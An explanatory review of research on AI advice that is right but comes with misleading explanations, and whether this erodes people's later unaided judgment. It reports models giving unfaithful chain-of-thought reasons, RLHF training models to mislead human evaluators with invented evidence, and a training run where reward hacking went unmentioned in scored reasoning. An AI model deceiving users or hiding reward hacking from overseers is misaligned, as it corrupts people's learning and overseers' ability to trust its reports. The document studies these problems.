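# Does AI help with misleading reasons wear down human judgment?

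## The question and how it can be tested

AI systems that help people make decisions usually give an answer and a reason for it. The answer can be right while the reason is wrong. For example, a system may identify a disease or a bird correctly but give a false explanation that sounds sensible. Someone who follows that answer still makes the right decision at the time. Researchers have only recently begun to ask whether seeing many such reasons makes people's judgment worse when they later work without AI. Few experiments test this directly, and none runs for long, so much of the evidence comes from related cases in which the AI's answers were also wrong or it gave no reasons.

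In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues gave students logic puzzles along with help from a mock-up of ChatGPT. In one puzzle, students had to discard a word from a list. The system correctly chose "flowers", but its explanation was that the remaining words are colours. The correct reason is that the remaining words are names of flowers, so the word "flowers" does not belong among them. The mistake is easy to believe because violet, rose and lilac are both flowers and colours, and a student who believes it can still solve the puzzle.

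The answer, "flowers", is the *advice*, and the reason, that the other words are colours, is the *explanation*. An explanation is *misleading* when it is plausible but does not support the advice, whether or not the advice is right. Cabitza and colleagues separate explanations that clash with the advice from explanations that fit the advice but have no bearing on the case. The colour explanation fits its advice, which makes it hard to catch. A reader can spot a clash between reason and answer without knowing the subject, but has to know the subject to spot a false reason that fits. People often turn to an AI because they lack that knowledge.

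A separate property is whether an explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it reports what actually led the system to its answer. If a real system had sorted the words by colour, its explanation would be faithful but false. If a system remembered the answer from its training data and then gave the proper reason about flowers, its explanation would be sound but unfaithful. Papers use "correct explanation" for both properties, which makes their results hard to compare. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean faithfulness, while *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean that the explanation matches the advice and the facts.

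### Right advice with a wrong explanation

AI advice and the explanation given for it can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. Spitzer and colleagues sorted earlier research on human–AI decisions into these combinations. The counts below are the number of works in each, and a couple of works appear in more than one.

| | Sound explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|
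| **Right advice** | Discards "flowers" because the other words name flowers. 10 works | Discards "flowers" because the other words are colours. 3 works |
| **Wrong advice** | Notes that all the words but one name flowers, then discards the wrong word. 11 works | Discards one of the flower names because it is not a colour. 4 works |

The question about people's own judgment concerns cases where the AI's advice is right but its explanation is misleading. Of the four combinations of right or wrong advice with a sound or misleading explanation, this one has been studied least. Wrong advice has attracted more attention because its effects are easier to see. *Overreliance*, which means following AI advice when it is wrong or when one's own judgment was better, leads to wrong answers.

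When an AI gives right advice with a bad reason, standard measures can count the result as a success. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) uses a decision tree to separate cases by whether the advice is right and whether the explanation is right. But the score built on that tree counts anyone who accepts right advice as relying on the AI correctly, whichever explanation came with it. A student who believes the false reason therefore scores the same as one who knows the true one. Morrison and colleagues warned that a non-expert identifying birds could come away with false information about a species.

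*Outcome feedback*, meaning learning whether an answer was right but not why, does not help much here. Suppose a trainee sees twenty cases in which the AI's advice is right but its explanation is misleading, and after each one she learns that the answer was correct. She would have received the same feedback if the explanations had been sound, so it is good evidence about the advice but no evidence about the explanations. It is natural to trust the explanations anyway, because they came with twenty right answers. Feedback can expose the error only once she applies the misleading reason herself to a new case and gets a wrong answer.

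The best case for feedback comes from *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025), which re-analysed 74 studies to compare human–AI pairs with the better of the two working alone. When people had AI explanations but no outcome feedback, the pairs did worse (a standardised difference of −0.31). When people had both, the estimate was positive (0.30), but its credible interval included zero. Berger and colleagues interpret this as people learning, through feedback, how far to trust the AI. That is plausible, but people can learn when to take an AI's advice and still be wrong about why its answers are right.

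### Losing a skill, never gaining it, and learning a wrong rule

The question is about *unaided performance*, meaning how well a person judges new cases without AI. It rests partly on *heuristics*, rules of thumb such as "curving, plant-like ornament means Art Nouveau; stepped, geometric ornament means Art Deco". Medical educators have named three ways unaided performance can end up low. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) reviewed the risks for trainees who lean on language models in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, and Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* lists all three from their review. Berzin and Topol (2025) apply the same terms to clinicians in general in *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance*.

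*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill that a person once had. To show it, a study has to test people who could already do the task. For example, it would be evidence of deskilling if experienced doctors scored lower unaided after a year of working with AI than before it, while similar doctors without AI scored about the same as before.

*Never-skilling* is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work from the start. A person's unaided score may well rise, but the sign of never-skilling is that it rises less than the scores of beginners who did the work themselves, and stops rising before the person is competent. *AI-induced deskilling in medicine*, a literature review, uses the more exact term "upskilling inhibition" for the reduction in chances to learn.

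*Mislearning*, which the medical writers call mis-skilling, means learning a wrong rule. The pattern of a person's mistakes can reveal it, but a low score alone can't, since a person who has forgotten everything also scores low. For example, someone who can't tell three architectural styles apart will guess, get about a third right, and confuse all three styles with one another. But if they have learned that plant-like ornament means Art Deco, they will tend to repeatedly mislabel Art Nouveau buildings as Art Deco. A test for mislearning therefore has to include cases where the right and wrong rules give different answers.

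A test also has to ask people what rule they are using. Baer and colleagues had 200 participants learn to predict how a simulated AI would classify line plots, with the supposedly decisive stretch of each line highlighted. Some participants predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had based its classifications on. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, and the task was to predict an AI rather than to judge anything in the world. Still, it directly shows that a person can be accurate and have the wrong idea of the rule.

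The three outcomes also differ in their likely causes. Deskilling and never-skilling can both follow from *cognitive offloading*, which means handing over a mental task to a tool. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) gives recall, synthesis, detection and ranking as examples of what clinicians hand over. Any harm from offloading comes from lack of practice, so an AI with flawless explanations could cause it just as well. Mislearning from explanations requires the explanations to contain false content and the person to absorb it. A user who copies the answers without reading the explanations gets little practice but is fairly safe from learning wrong rules, whereas a user who studies every explanation gets more mental exercise but also takes in more false content. Only a *check*, the person's own attempt to test whether the evidence supports the answer, guards against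 both risks.

### What an adequate test needs

An experiment that could settle the question would first measure how well people perform without AI, then randomly assign them to four groups working on the same cases: no AI, advice alone, advice with sound explanations, and advice with misleading explanations. The advice would always be correct. Participants would then take a test on new cases without AI, and ideally another some weeks later. Comparing each pair of groups would isolate a different effect.

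| Comparison | What a difference in later unaided performance shows |
|---|---|
| Advice alone against no AI | The effect of receiving answers instead of working them out |
| Sound explanations against advice alone | What good reasons add |
| Misleading explanations against advice alone | What bad reasons add or take away |
| Misleading against sound explanations | The size of the gap, but not whether good reasons helped or bad ones harmed |
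| Misleading explanations against no AI | Whether people end up better or worse off than if they had practised alone |

Most experiments lack one or more of these pieces, so they support narrower conclusions. For example, if a study compares only sound and misleading explanations, without a no-AI group, people given misleading ones may score lower at the end because they improved less, not because their judgment deteriorated. Spitzer and colleagues ran all four groups in an experiment on architectural styles, and the people given misleading explanations still scored higher at the end than the people with no AI.

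To test whether AI help wears down a skill, a study needs both a measurement taken beforehand and a comparison group without AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 124 people solved ordering puzzles before, during and after a period when some of them could buy hints from a simulated AI. The hints were always right and came with no reasons, so the study bears on AI help in general rather than on misleading reasons. From the first phase to the last, the group without AI gained 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, the group with expensive hints gained 1.66, and the group with cheap hints gained 1.32. Final accuracy was about the same in all groups, but the cheap-hint group took 112 seconds a puzzle, against 92 for the group without AI. If the study had lacked a group without AI, the gain of 1.32 would look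 like proof that AI teaches people to solve puzzles, and if it had lacked the first measurement, the cheap-hint group's slower finish would look like a lost skill. Taken together, the two comparisons suggest that people with cheap hints improved less, though this is tentative because the difference between 1.95 and 1.32 passed only a lenient statistical test.

People's scores with AI help are a poor substitute for their unaided scores. When Wu and colleagues predicted last-phase scores from middle-phase scores, the predictions were too high for people who had used hints and too low for people who had not. Greengrass similarly argues that clinicians' good results with AI can hide a decline that appears only when the AI is off. But a drop from the assisted score to the unaided one proves little by itself, because removing a useful aid lowers performance whether or not the person's skill has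 changed. The relevant comparison is between unaided scores before and after AI use.

Some otherwise well-built trials don't test people's judgment after the AI is taken away. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 111 medical students answered 25 diagnostic questions with no AI, with reliable AI or with persuasive but flawed AI. The students with flawed AI did worse than those with none. According to the paper, the trial scored students while they had access to the help. The result shows that flawed AI can pull people towards wrong answers while they use it, but not whether it affects their judgment afterwards.

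Random assignment matters too, and letting people choose whether to get help undermines it. In the puzzle study, people who chose to ask for hints went on to score 3.42 on average, compared with 3.86 for people who never asked. Hints may hold people back, but it is equally possible that people who find the puzzles hard are the ones who ask for hints.

The final test is better given after a delay, because an immediate test picks up tiredness and the disruption of losing a tool along with any real change in skill. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people over four weeks as they judged news items with and without a chatbot. Accuracy on unaided items straight after chatbot use fell by 7.7 percentage points per step, while accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by 3.5. Had the researchers tested only straight after use, they would have seen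 the steeper decline and missed the partial recovery between sessions. A delay can also reveal harm that an immediate test misses. Greengrass points to research on learning in which the conditions that make practice harder also make its results last longer, so a group that had easier practice may do well at first and worse a month later.

In the puzzle study, everyone saw the correct solution after each problem, so people without AI could learn from their mistakes. If the no-AI group never sees the right answers, the AI groups have an advantage unrelated to explanations, because correct advice shows them the answers. A fair comparison gives everyone outcome feedback, and a better one varies it, since feedback might make a wrong reason look proven. Berger and colleagues found that the typical study was a single session of about 30 trials with no practice or outcome feedback. Only 10 of the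 74 studies gave any feedback, and none varied whether people received it.

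## How AI systems give right answers with wrong reasons

The false reason about colours in the flower puzzle came from a mock-up that researchers built for an experiment. Real AI systems produce similar reasons unintentionally. Finding an answer and producing a reason for it are partly separate processes, so a system can get the answer right and still give a wrong reason.

### How an answer and its reason come apart

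The answer and the reason are most clearly separate when different programs produce them. Many image classifiers output only a label, such as "malignant", so developers add a second program to supply a reason. One common kind covers parts of the image in turn, records how far the classifier's confidence falls each time, and highlights the parts that made the most difference. The highlighting is only an estimate of what the classifier relies on. If the classifier relies on two regions that carry the same information, covering either one changes little, so the program may highlight neither. Even when the highlighting is accurate, the viewer has to guess what mattered about the region. Someone who sees the edge of a mole highlighted may conclude that ragged edges mean cancer, when the classifier was responding to the colour there.

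A language model writes its answer and its reason word by word, as one text. When the answer comes first, the written reason cannot have led to it, and the model only has to write a reason that fits. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) describes models that sometimes guessed correctly on true-or-false questions and then gave faulty steps. For Google's Gemma, about 96% of the outputs that contained any error had a right answer with wrong steps. A guess between two options is right half the time, so true-or-false questions produce many such cases.

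Models now usually write out their steps before answering, a practice called *chain of thought*. The steps can influence the answer, but they can also contain mistakes that don't change it. On multiple-choice questions, a model whose calculation is slightly off can pick the nearest option and be right. If the correct option is "something else", almost any wrong result leads the model to choose it, and this accounted for about 11% of the faulty multiple-choice outputs from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Models can also reach right answers through faulty steps when there are no options. *From Scores to Steps* (2025), on medical calculations, includes a case in which a model invented several intermediate details and still reached the correct final value.

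A model can reach a right answer by a bad method. Suppose someone asks it for the smallest value of x + 1/x, where x is positive. The model tries 1, 2 and 3, gets 2, 2.5 and 3.33, and answers 2. The answer is correct, but testing three values of x doesn't rule out a smaller result at another. A student who uses the same method on x + 2/x will get 3, 3 and 3.67 and answer 3, but the minimum is about 2.83, at a value of x between 1 and 2.

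Readers directly learn a wrong rule only when an explanation is unsound, whether or not it is faithful. If the model reports its three trials as its reason, the explanation is faithful, but the student learns a bad method. If it instead guesses 2 and then writes a proper proof (the expression minus 2 equals (x − 1)²/x, which is never negative), the student learns something true from an unfaithful explanation. Unfaithful explanations still give people a wrong idea of how the system works, and so of when to trust it. They also make a right answer less informative, because a right answer is some evidence that the written steps were good only if those steps produced it.

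### Whether models report what led to their answers

Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that a model can take its answer from a superficial cue in the prompt, such as the first option being correct in every worked example, and then write a chain of thought that justifies the answer on other grounds. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the chain of thought short or inserted errors into it, and models could still reach the correct answer. In those cases, the answer probably did not depend on every step. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises both studies.

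In those experiments, researchers planted the cues or the damage, so the results don't show how often models give unfaithful reasons in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for such reasons in answers to standard test questions with no planted hints. One sign is a pair of contradictory answers. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and yes again when asked whether B is longer than A, giving a different argument each time. One of those answers may well be right and its argument may look fine, but the answer could have come from a general leaning towards "yes".

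Newer *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, do somewhat better. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a planted hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews later work, including a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without such training. That comparison used only one set of exam questions and one kind of hint, which plays on a model's tendency to agree with the user. The review also cites evidence that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than the text it shows the user, which is often all the user sees. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on legal cases and recorded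 thousands of tokens (word fragments) of internal reasoning per case. OpenAI releases only a summary of that reasoning, and under one set of instructions the summary was empty half the time.

All of these methods infer faithfulness from behaviour. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), discussed in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, point out that existing tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not what happens inside it. A model can pass such a test and still give reasons that had little influence on its answer.

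### How often right answers come with flawed reasons

A few studies have specifically counted flaws in the reasons AI models give for right answers. In medicine, *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had physicians grade the reasons behind a model's diagnoses. In mathematics, *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used graduate students as graders, and *Reasoning Jury* (2026) used other AI models. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested small models on science, arithmetic and general knowledge.

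| Study | Task and model | Who or what graded | Flaws behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 207 image questions from a medical journal; GPT-4 with vision, October 2023 and March 2024 | Nine physicians, one per question | 35.5% of right answers had a flaw in at least one part of the explanation |
| Guo and colleagues | 146 competition problems; DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, 2025 | Mathematics graduate students, in three rounds of review | 59 of 117 right answers (50.4%) lacked sound reasoning |
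| *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* | Three sets of questions; Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, 2026 | The paper's own reasoning score | 50–69% of right answers, depending on the model |
| *Reasoning Jury* | A 2026 American mathematics contest; nemotron-3-super | A panel of AI models | 0.99 defects per right answer, of which 0.17 were fatal to the argument |

The percentages differ partly because the graders used different standards. Guo and colleagues counted a solution as unsound if it had even one unjustified step. That is the right standard for a proof, but a reader can still learn a lot from a solution with one gap. Their graders also found guesses based on a few examples, circular arguments and plain logical errors, which are more likely to mislead readers.

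In the medical study, the type of flaw matters more than the total. Among right answers, 27.2% had a flaw in the description of the image, 12.4% in the step-by-step reasoning and 8.9% in the medical knowledge. For example, the model correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but failed to recognise that two skin lesions, seen from different angles, came from the same disease. A mistake like that mostly concerns one patient, whereas a false medical fact can carry over to other patients. The share of right answers that would teach a doctor a wrong general rule is therefore probably well below 35.5%, though a flawed image description could also give a trainee a wrong idea of what a disease looks like. The grading was also somewhat uncertain. When more physicians graded 34 of the cases, they agreed only moderately on the image descriptions (kappa 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance)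 and better on the reasoning (0.70).

*Reasoning Jury* reports the average number of defects per solution, not the share of solutions affected, but the average sets an upper limit on that share. One model's right answers had 0.17 fatal defects on average, so at most 17% of them can have had any. Its wrong answers averaged 4.86 defects, 2.31 of them fatal. A right answer is therefore evidence of better reasoning, but far from proof of it.

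The reliability of AI graders depends on what they grade. In the study of medical calculations, an AI grader agreed with experts on 78% to 98% of judgments about single stages, such as whether the model had chosen the right formula. Guo and colleagues found that AI graders struggled to catch flaws in whole mathematical solutions. Raina and colleagues found that AI graders of legal reasoning were consistent but agreed only weakly with trained law students.

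The legal study doesn't report how often the model reached the right outcome for the wrong reasons, but its results show that a right outcome can reveal little about the reasoning behind it. GPT-5.4 read the facts of freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights, predicted whether the court would find a violation, and explained why. Three senior law students compared the explanations with the court's own in 22 cases. With minimal instructions, the model predicted 82% of outcomes correctly. When a legal expert supplied the proper steps of analysis, the students' rating for thoroughness rose from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5, but accuracy fell to 77%. Answering "violation" every time would also have scored 77%. Raina and colleagues call the model's analyses structurally complete but shallow, which seems a little harsh given average marks of around 4 out of 5.

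### How training separates answers from reasons

Developers train many models by *reinforcement learning*. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes similar attempts more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a proper proof that the minimum is 2 and a lucky set of three trials earn the same reward, so training encourages both. Human trainees who get feedback only on outcomes are likewise rewarded for both sound reasoning and luck.

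Guo and colleagues blame this kind of reward for the flawed solutions they found. Their explanation is plausible, but their study can't confirm it because both models had this training, leaving no comparison. There is some evidence that training on the reasoning itself helps. *MedGuideX* (2026) trained a small model on the decision logic in clinical guidelines. Two physicians then compared its explanations with GPT-5.0's in 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly, without knowing which model wrote which. The paper reports that the training improved the reasoning in ways that the physicians could see but accuracy alone did not show.

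Training a model to win human approval can also favour convincing arguments over sound ones, if the people rating them can't tell the difference. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and the first model trains to score well on those predictions. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They had 35 people judge answers about long passages, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students judge computer programs, with ten minutes each. RLHF barely changed how often the model was right, but it made people more likely to accept its wrong outputs. On the passages, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. On the programs, it rose from 30%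 to 48%.

Before RLHF, the model's invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and its arguments could start by defending one option and end by defending the other. After RLHF, the model invented believable statistics and argued consistently for its wrong answer. Wen and colleagues also trained comparison models on whether the output was correct, and those models misled people far less often when they were wrong.

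In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious faults in Wen and colleagues' experiment. During training, the software cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passages at all. A model trained this way can hardly learn to answer correctly, so it can only learn to sound correct. When they supplied the full text, used a newer model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests with people. They also accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their results mean that the size of the effect in the original study is a poor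 guide to ordinary RLHF.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) supports the basic mechanism under a more extreme reward, based only on how far a model changed a receiver's belief. In one set of tests with a stubborn receiver, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. Neither this study nor the one by Wen and colleagues measured bad reasons for right answers. But a reward for convincing people would have the same weakness when the answer is right, because a convincing false reason can get as much reward as a sound one.

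Scoring the written reasoning itself can also backfire. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that scored the reasoning. Google looked for *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score by exploiting a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

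In a comparable run where the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that pressure on the written reasoning caused the difference. This was a small run and not part of any released model. Under that pressure, the written reasoning became a less faithful record of what the model was doing. Developers who try to improve explanations by scoring how they read could likewise get better-looking text with the same underlying faults.

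### Whether stronger models make the problem rarer

As models improve, flawed reasons behind right answers probably become rarer on tasks of fixed difficulty. In its contest results, *Reasoning Jury* found fatal defects in at most 17% of right answers, compared with the 50% that Guo and colleagues found a year earlier, although the problems, graders and standards all differed. The models that Guo and colleagues and Jin and colleagues tested are far behind those of late 2026, so their rates should not be taken as current.

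But people give stronger models harder tasks. In the study by Guo and colleagues, 54–58% of right answers on the two easier sets of problems had sound reasoning, but none of the 13 right answers on International Mathematical Olympiad problems did. Flawed reasons seem to be most common near the limit of a model's ability, and as that limit rises, fewer people can check the reasoning there. Among the small models, Qwen-2.5-7B was relatively strong but had the highest rate of flawed reasoning behind right answers, 69%. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* suggests that the model's longer explanations left more room for error.

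The remaining flaws are also hard to spot from how an explanation is written. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning tasks* (2026) checked answers from Gemini, GPT and Claude models against criteria written by medical experts. All three models met every criterion for style, but only 28.5% to 42.3% of those for reasoning. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added an irrelevant passage to graduate economics questions and gave them to 38 models. Accuracy fell from 62% to 49%, while the explanations kept their form and coherence. Both results include wrong answers as well as right ones, but they show that fluent, well-organised writing is weak evidence of sound reasoning.

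A reader therefore has to judge the content, which takes knowledge of the subject. In the study by Jin and colleagues, physicians who answered more questions correctly also found flaws in a larger share of the model's explanations (rank correlation 0.92 across nine specialties). Nine physicians is a small sample, and the questions differed between specialties. Still, the physicians had the official answers and explanations in front of them when grading, which someone asking an AI for help would not have.

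## Why people accept a bad reason

People who ask an AI for help usually have to decide whether to accept its answer. They treat its reason as a clue to whether the answer is right, and seldom judge the reason itself. A fluent, relevant-sounding reason suggests that the system knows the subject. It also makes readers feel they understand the answer, so they see less need to check it. That feeling is often mistaken. People tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work, which psychologists call the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

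An explanation can have these effects without containing any information. A *placebic explanation* has the form of a reason but no content. An example is "The system recommends option A because A best matches its analysis", which would fit any option. Cabitza and colleagues describe an experiment by Eiband and colleagues (2019) in which placebic explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. A misleading explanation can produce the same trust and, unlike a placebic one, can also teach the reader a wrong rule.

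### What a reason adds to the answer

An AI's answer is persuasive by itself, so researchers measuring the effect of a reason have to compare people who see both with people who see only the answer. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*. In one half of their experiment, 589 people rated news headlines from 1 to 5 for how true they seemed, saw an AI's verdict of true or false, and could then change their rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Some people saw only the verdicts, while others also saw short explanations written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model.

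A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. The verdict had the larger effect, but the explanation added considerably to it. Doing well on a test of reflective thinking gave people no clear protection. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were, if anything, slightly more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation.

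Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This doesn't necessarily mean that false reasons are more convincing, because an honest verdict often matches what someone already thinks and so leaves little to change. The researchers also had not planned this comparison in advance.

The other half of the experiment used trivia, and one of the paper's printed examples has its labels swapped. It presents "matte black" as the honest description of an aircraft's black box and "bright orange" as the deceptive one, but black boxes are orange. The main results come from the headlines, so the mistake hardly affects them. The researchers had checked whether each explanation was true but still missed a false one that sounded sensible.

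In practice, AI advice is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) studied this situation with 228 evaluators, who screened 48 proposals from a social-innovation challenge. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some also saw a written rationale for the recommendation. A panel of four human experts set the standard for which recommendations were right. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a business article on the study, evaluators who saw the AI's recommendations matched them about 75% of the time, with or without a rationale, compared with 54% for those who worked alone.

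The AI's rationale mattered mostly when the AI recommended rejection. Evaluators who read a rationale were more likely to follow that recommendation, so they rejected more proposals that the experts wanted to advance, but they also let fewer weak proposals through. Whether this did more harm than good depends on which mistake is worse. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the researchers' conclusion that the rationales worked by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

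According to the 2025 abstract, both groups with AI did better than people working alone, but in the later version that Wright quotes, only the bare recommendations improved decisions. In both versions, the rationales made people more compliant than the bare recommendations did, but no more accurate.

A displayed reason can even lead people to neglect information the AI lacks. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people play hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings for education and experience, and a hidden formula determined who was a good hire. In the second half of the experiment, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which carried the most weight in the formula. The researchers told them the AI could not see this rating. For every candidate, participants first decided alone, then saw the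 AI's recommendation and decided again, earning money for each correct decision. The AI was right about some candidates and wrong about others. The reasoning shown with each recommendation was an edited version of what the model had written, so its main fault was leaving out personality fit.

In the second half, people agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.7% when they saw a long version, and 81.3% when they saw a brief one, so length doesn't seem to be what persuades people. Accuracy rose by 18.2 percentage points from the first half to the second among people who saw no reasoning, but by 15.0 points among those who saw the long version.

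Part of that gap may arise because seeing the reasoning slightly improved accuracy in the first half, when the AI had the same information as the participants. The effects are also small. But these participants knew exactly what the reasoning left out, and it still drew them towards the AI's answer. Someone who doesn't know what is wrong with a reason is presumably more easily misled by it.

### When the advice is right and the reason is wrong

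In all three of those experiments, the AI's advice was wrong at least some of the time. Two smaller experiments looked at bad reasons attached to good advice. In the first, which included the flower puzzle, Cabitza and colleagues gave 19 logic puzzles to 22 students on a master's course in AI. The mock-up of ChatGPT gave right answers to 13 of them, seven with sound explanations and six with misleading ones. It gave wrong answers to the other six, all with misleading explanations. The researchers put nine of the right answers first to build trust.

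When the advice was right, students were significantly less accurate if the explanation was misleading. The difference was large, and a randomly chosen accuracy score from the puzzles with sound explanations would be higher than one from the puzzles with misleading explanations about 79% of the time. Misleading explanations harmed students who did badly overall more than students who did well. Confidence did not differ significantly (p = 0.086), which Cabitza and colleagues take as a sign that students had not realised the explanations were misleading. They may be right, but with only 22 students the test could easily have missed a real drop in confidence.

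Anyone who copied the advice would have been right, so the lower accuracy means that some students must have rejected it. Cabitza and colleagues call this the *XAI halo effect* (XAI stands for explainable AI), meaning that a bad explanation makes good advice look bad too. Yet they also write that students seemed satisfied with the explanations and did not verify the advice, which sounds more like acceptance. Some students may have rejected the advice while others accepted it. The experiment did not show the same puzzle with two different explanations, so the puzzles with misleading explanations may also have been harder.

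Rejecting right advice harms students differently than learning a bad rule does. A student who finds the colour explanation unconvincing and so picks another word gets the puzzle wrong but doesn't learn the false rule about colours. The fall in accuracy comes from students like this one. It doesn't show how many others believed the explanation, and those students matter more for the question of later judgment.

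In the other experiment, eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 cases (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*). They chose first alone, then with an AI's recommended dose, and then with that dose and an explanation. The explanation listed the factors behind the dose, such as recent blood sugar readings, and how far each one pushed it up or down. The clinicians' average error, compared with an expert panel, fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then to 0.89, though the second drop was not statistically significant. Meanwhile, their confidence rose from 7.2 to 7.8 and then to 8.5 out of 10.

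For 10 cases, He and colleagues kept the AI's real dose but, without the clinicians' knowledge, shuffled the explanation so that factors appeared with the wrong effects. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, and the less experienced clinicians were the most affected. The recommended doses were as good as the AI's usual ones, though dosing, unlike a puzzle, has no single correct answer. The measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so it is unclear how much the dosing itself got worse. In both experiments, less able or less experienced people were more vulnerable, but with only 22 students and eight clinicians, this finding is tentative.

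### How little people check

Many people adopt an AI's answer as their own with little or no scrutiny. Shaw and Nave (2026) call this *cognitive surrender* in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which the person keeps thinking about the result.

In their first experiment, 359 people answered seven questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. The ball costs 5 cents. About two thirds of the participants could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short rationale.

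People consulted the AI on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They were correct 45.8% of the time with no AI available, 71.0% when the AI was right, and 31.5% when it was wrong. The 79.8% figure somewhat overstates the AI's influence, because people working alone also got more than half of the questions wrong, and some of those who accepted a wrong answer would have given it anyway. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm from wrong answers.

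Shaw and Nave had no group that saw the AI's answers without reasons, so their results don't show how much the reasons contributed. Participants with access to the AI reported more confidence than those without it (77% versus 65%), even though about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose. Of two further experiments, one added time pressure and the other paid people for right answers and gave them feedback. These changes affected how well people did, but people still tended to be right when the AI was right and wrong when it was wrong.

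People check so little partly because they often barely read the explanation. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found this by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* They asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. The suggestions were right about 73% of the time. Most participants also saw explanations, and those participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases.

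In one case, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in the explanation, telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of the people given this test, 87% failed to follow the instruction. That figure probably overstates how many people didn't read the text. The researchers concede that they hid the instruction too well, and some people may have read it but refused to give an answer they knew was wrong.

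In that case, the AI agreed with every participant's first choice. Across the whole experiment, people took about 46% less time to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them than when it disagreed. This suggests that someone who already has the right answer may skim a false reason and absorb little of it. Someone with no answer of their own, as is often true of beginners, has more cause to read the explanation closely, because they expect to learn from it why the answer is right.

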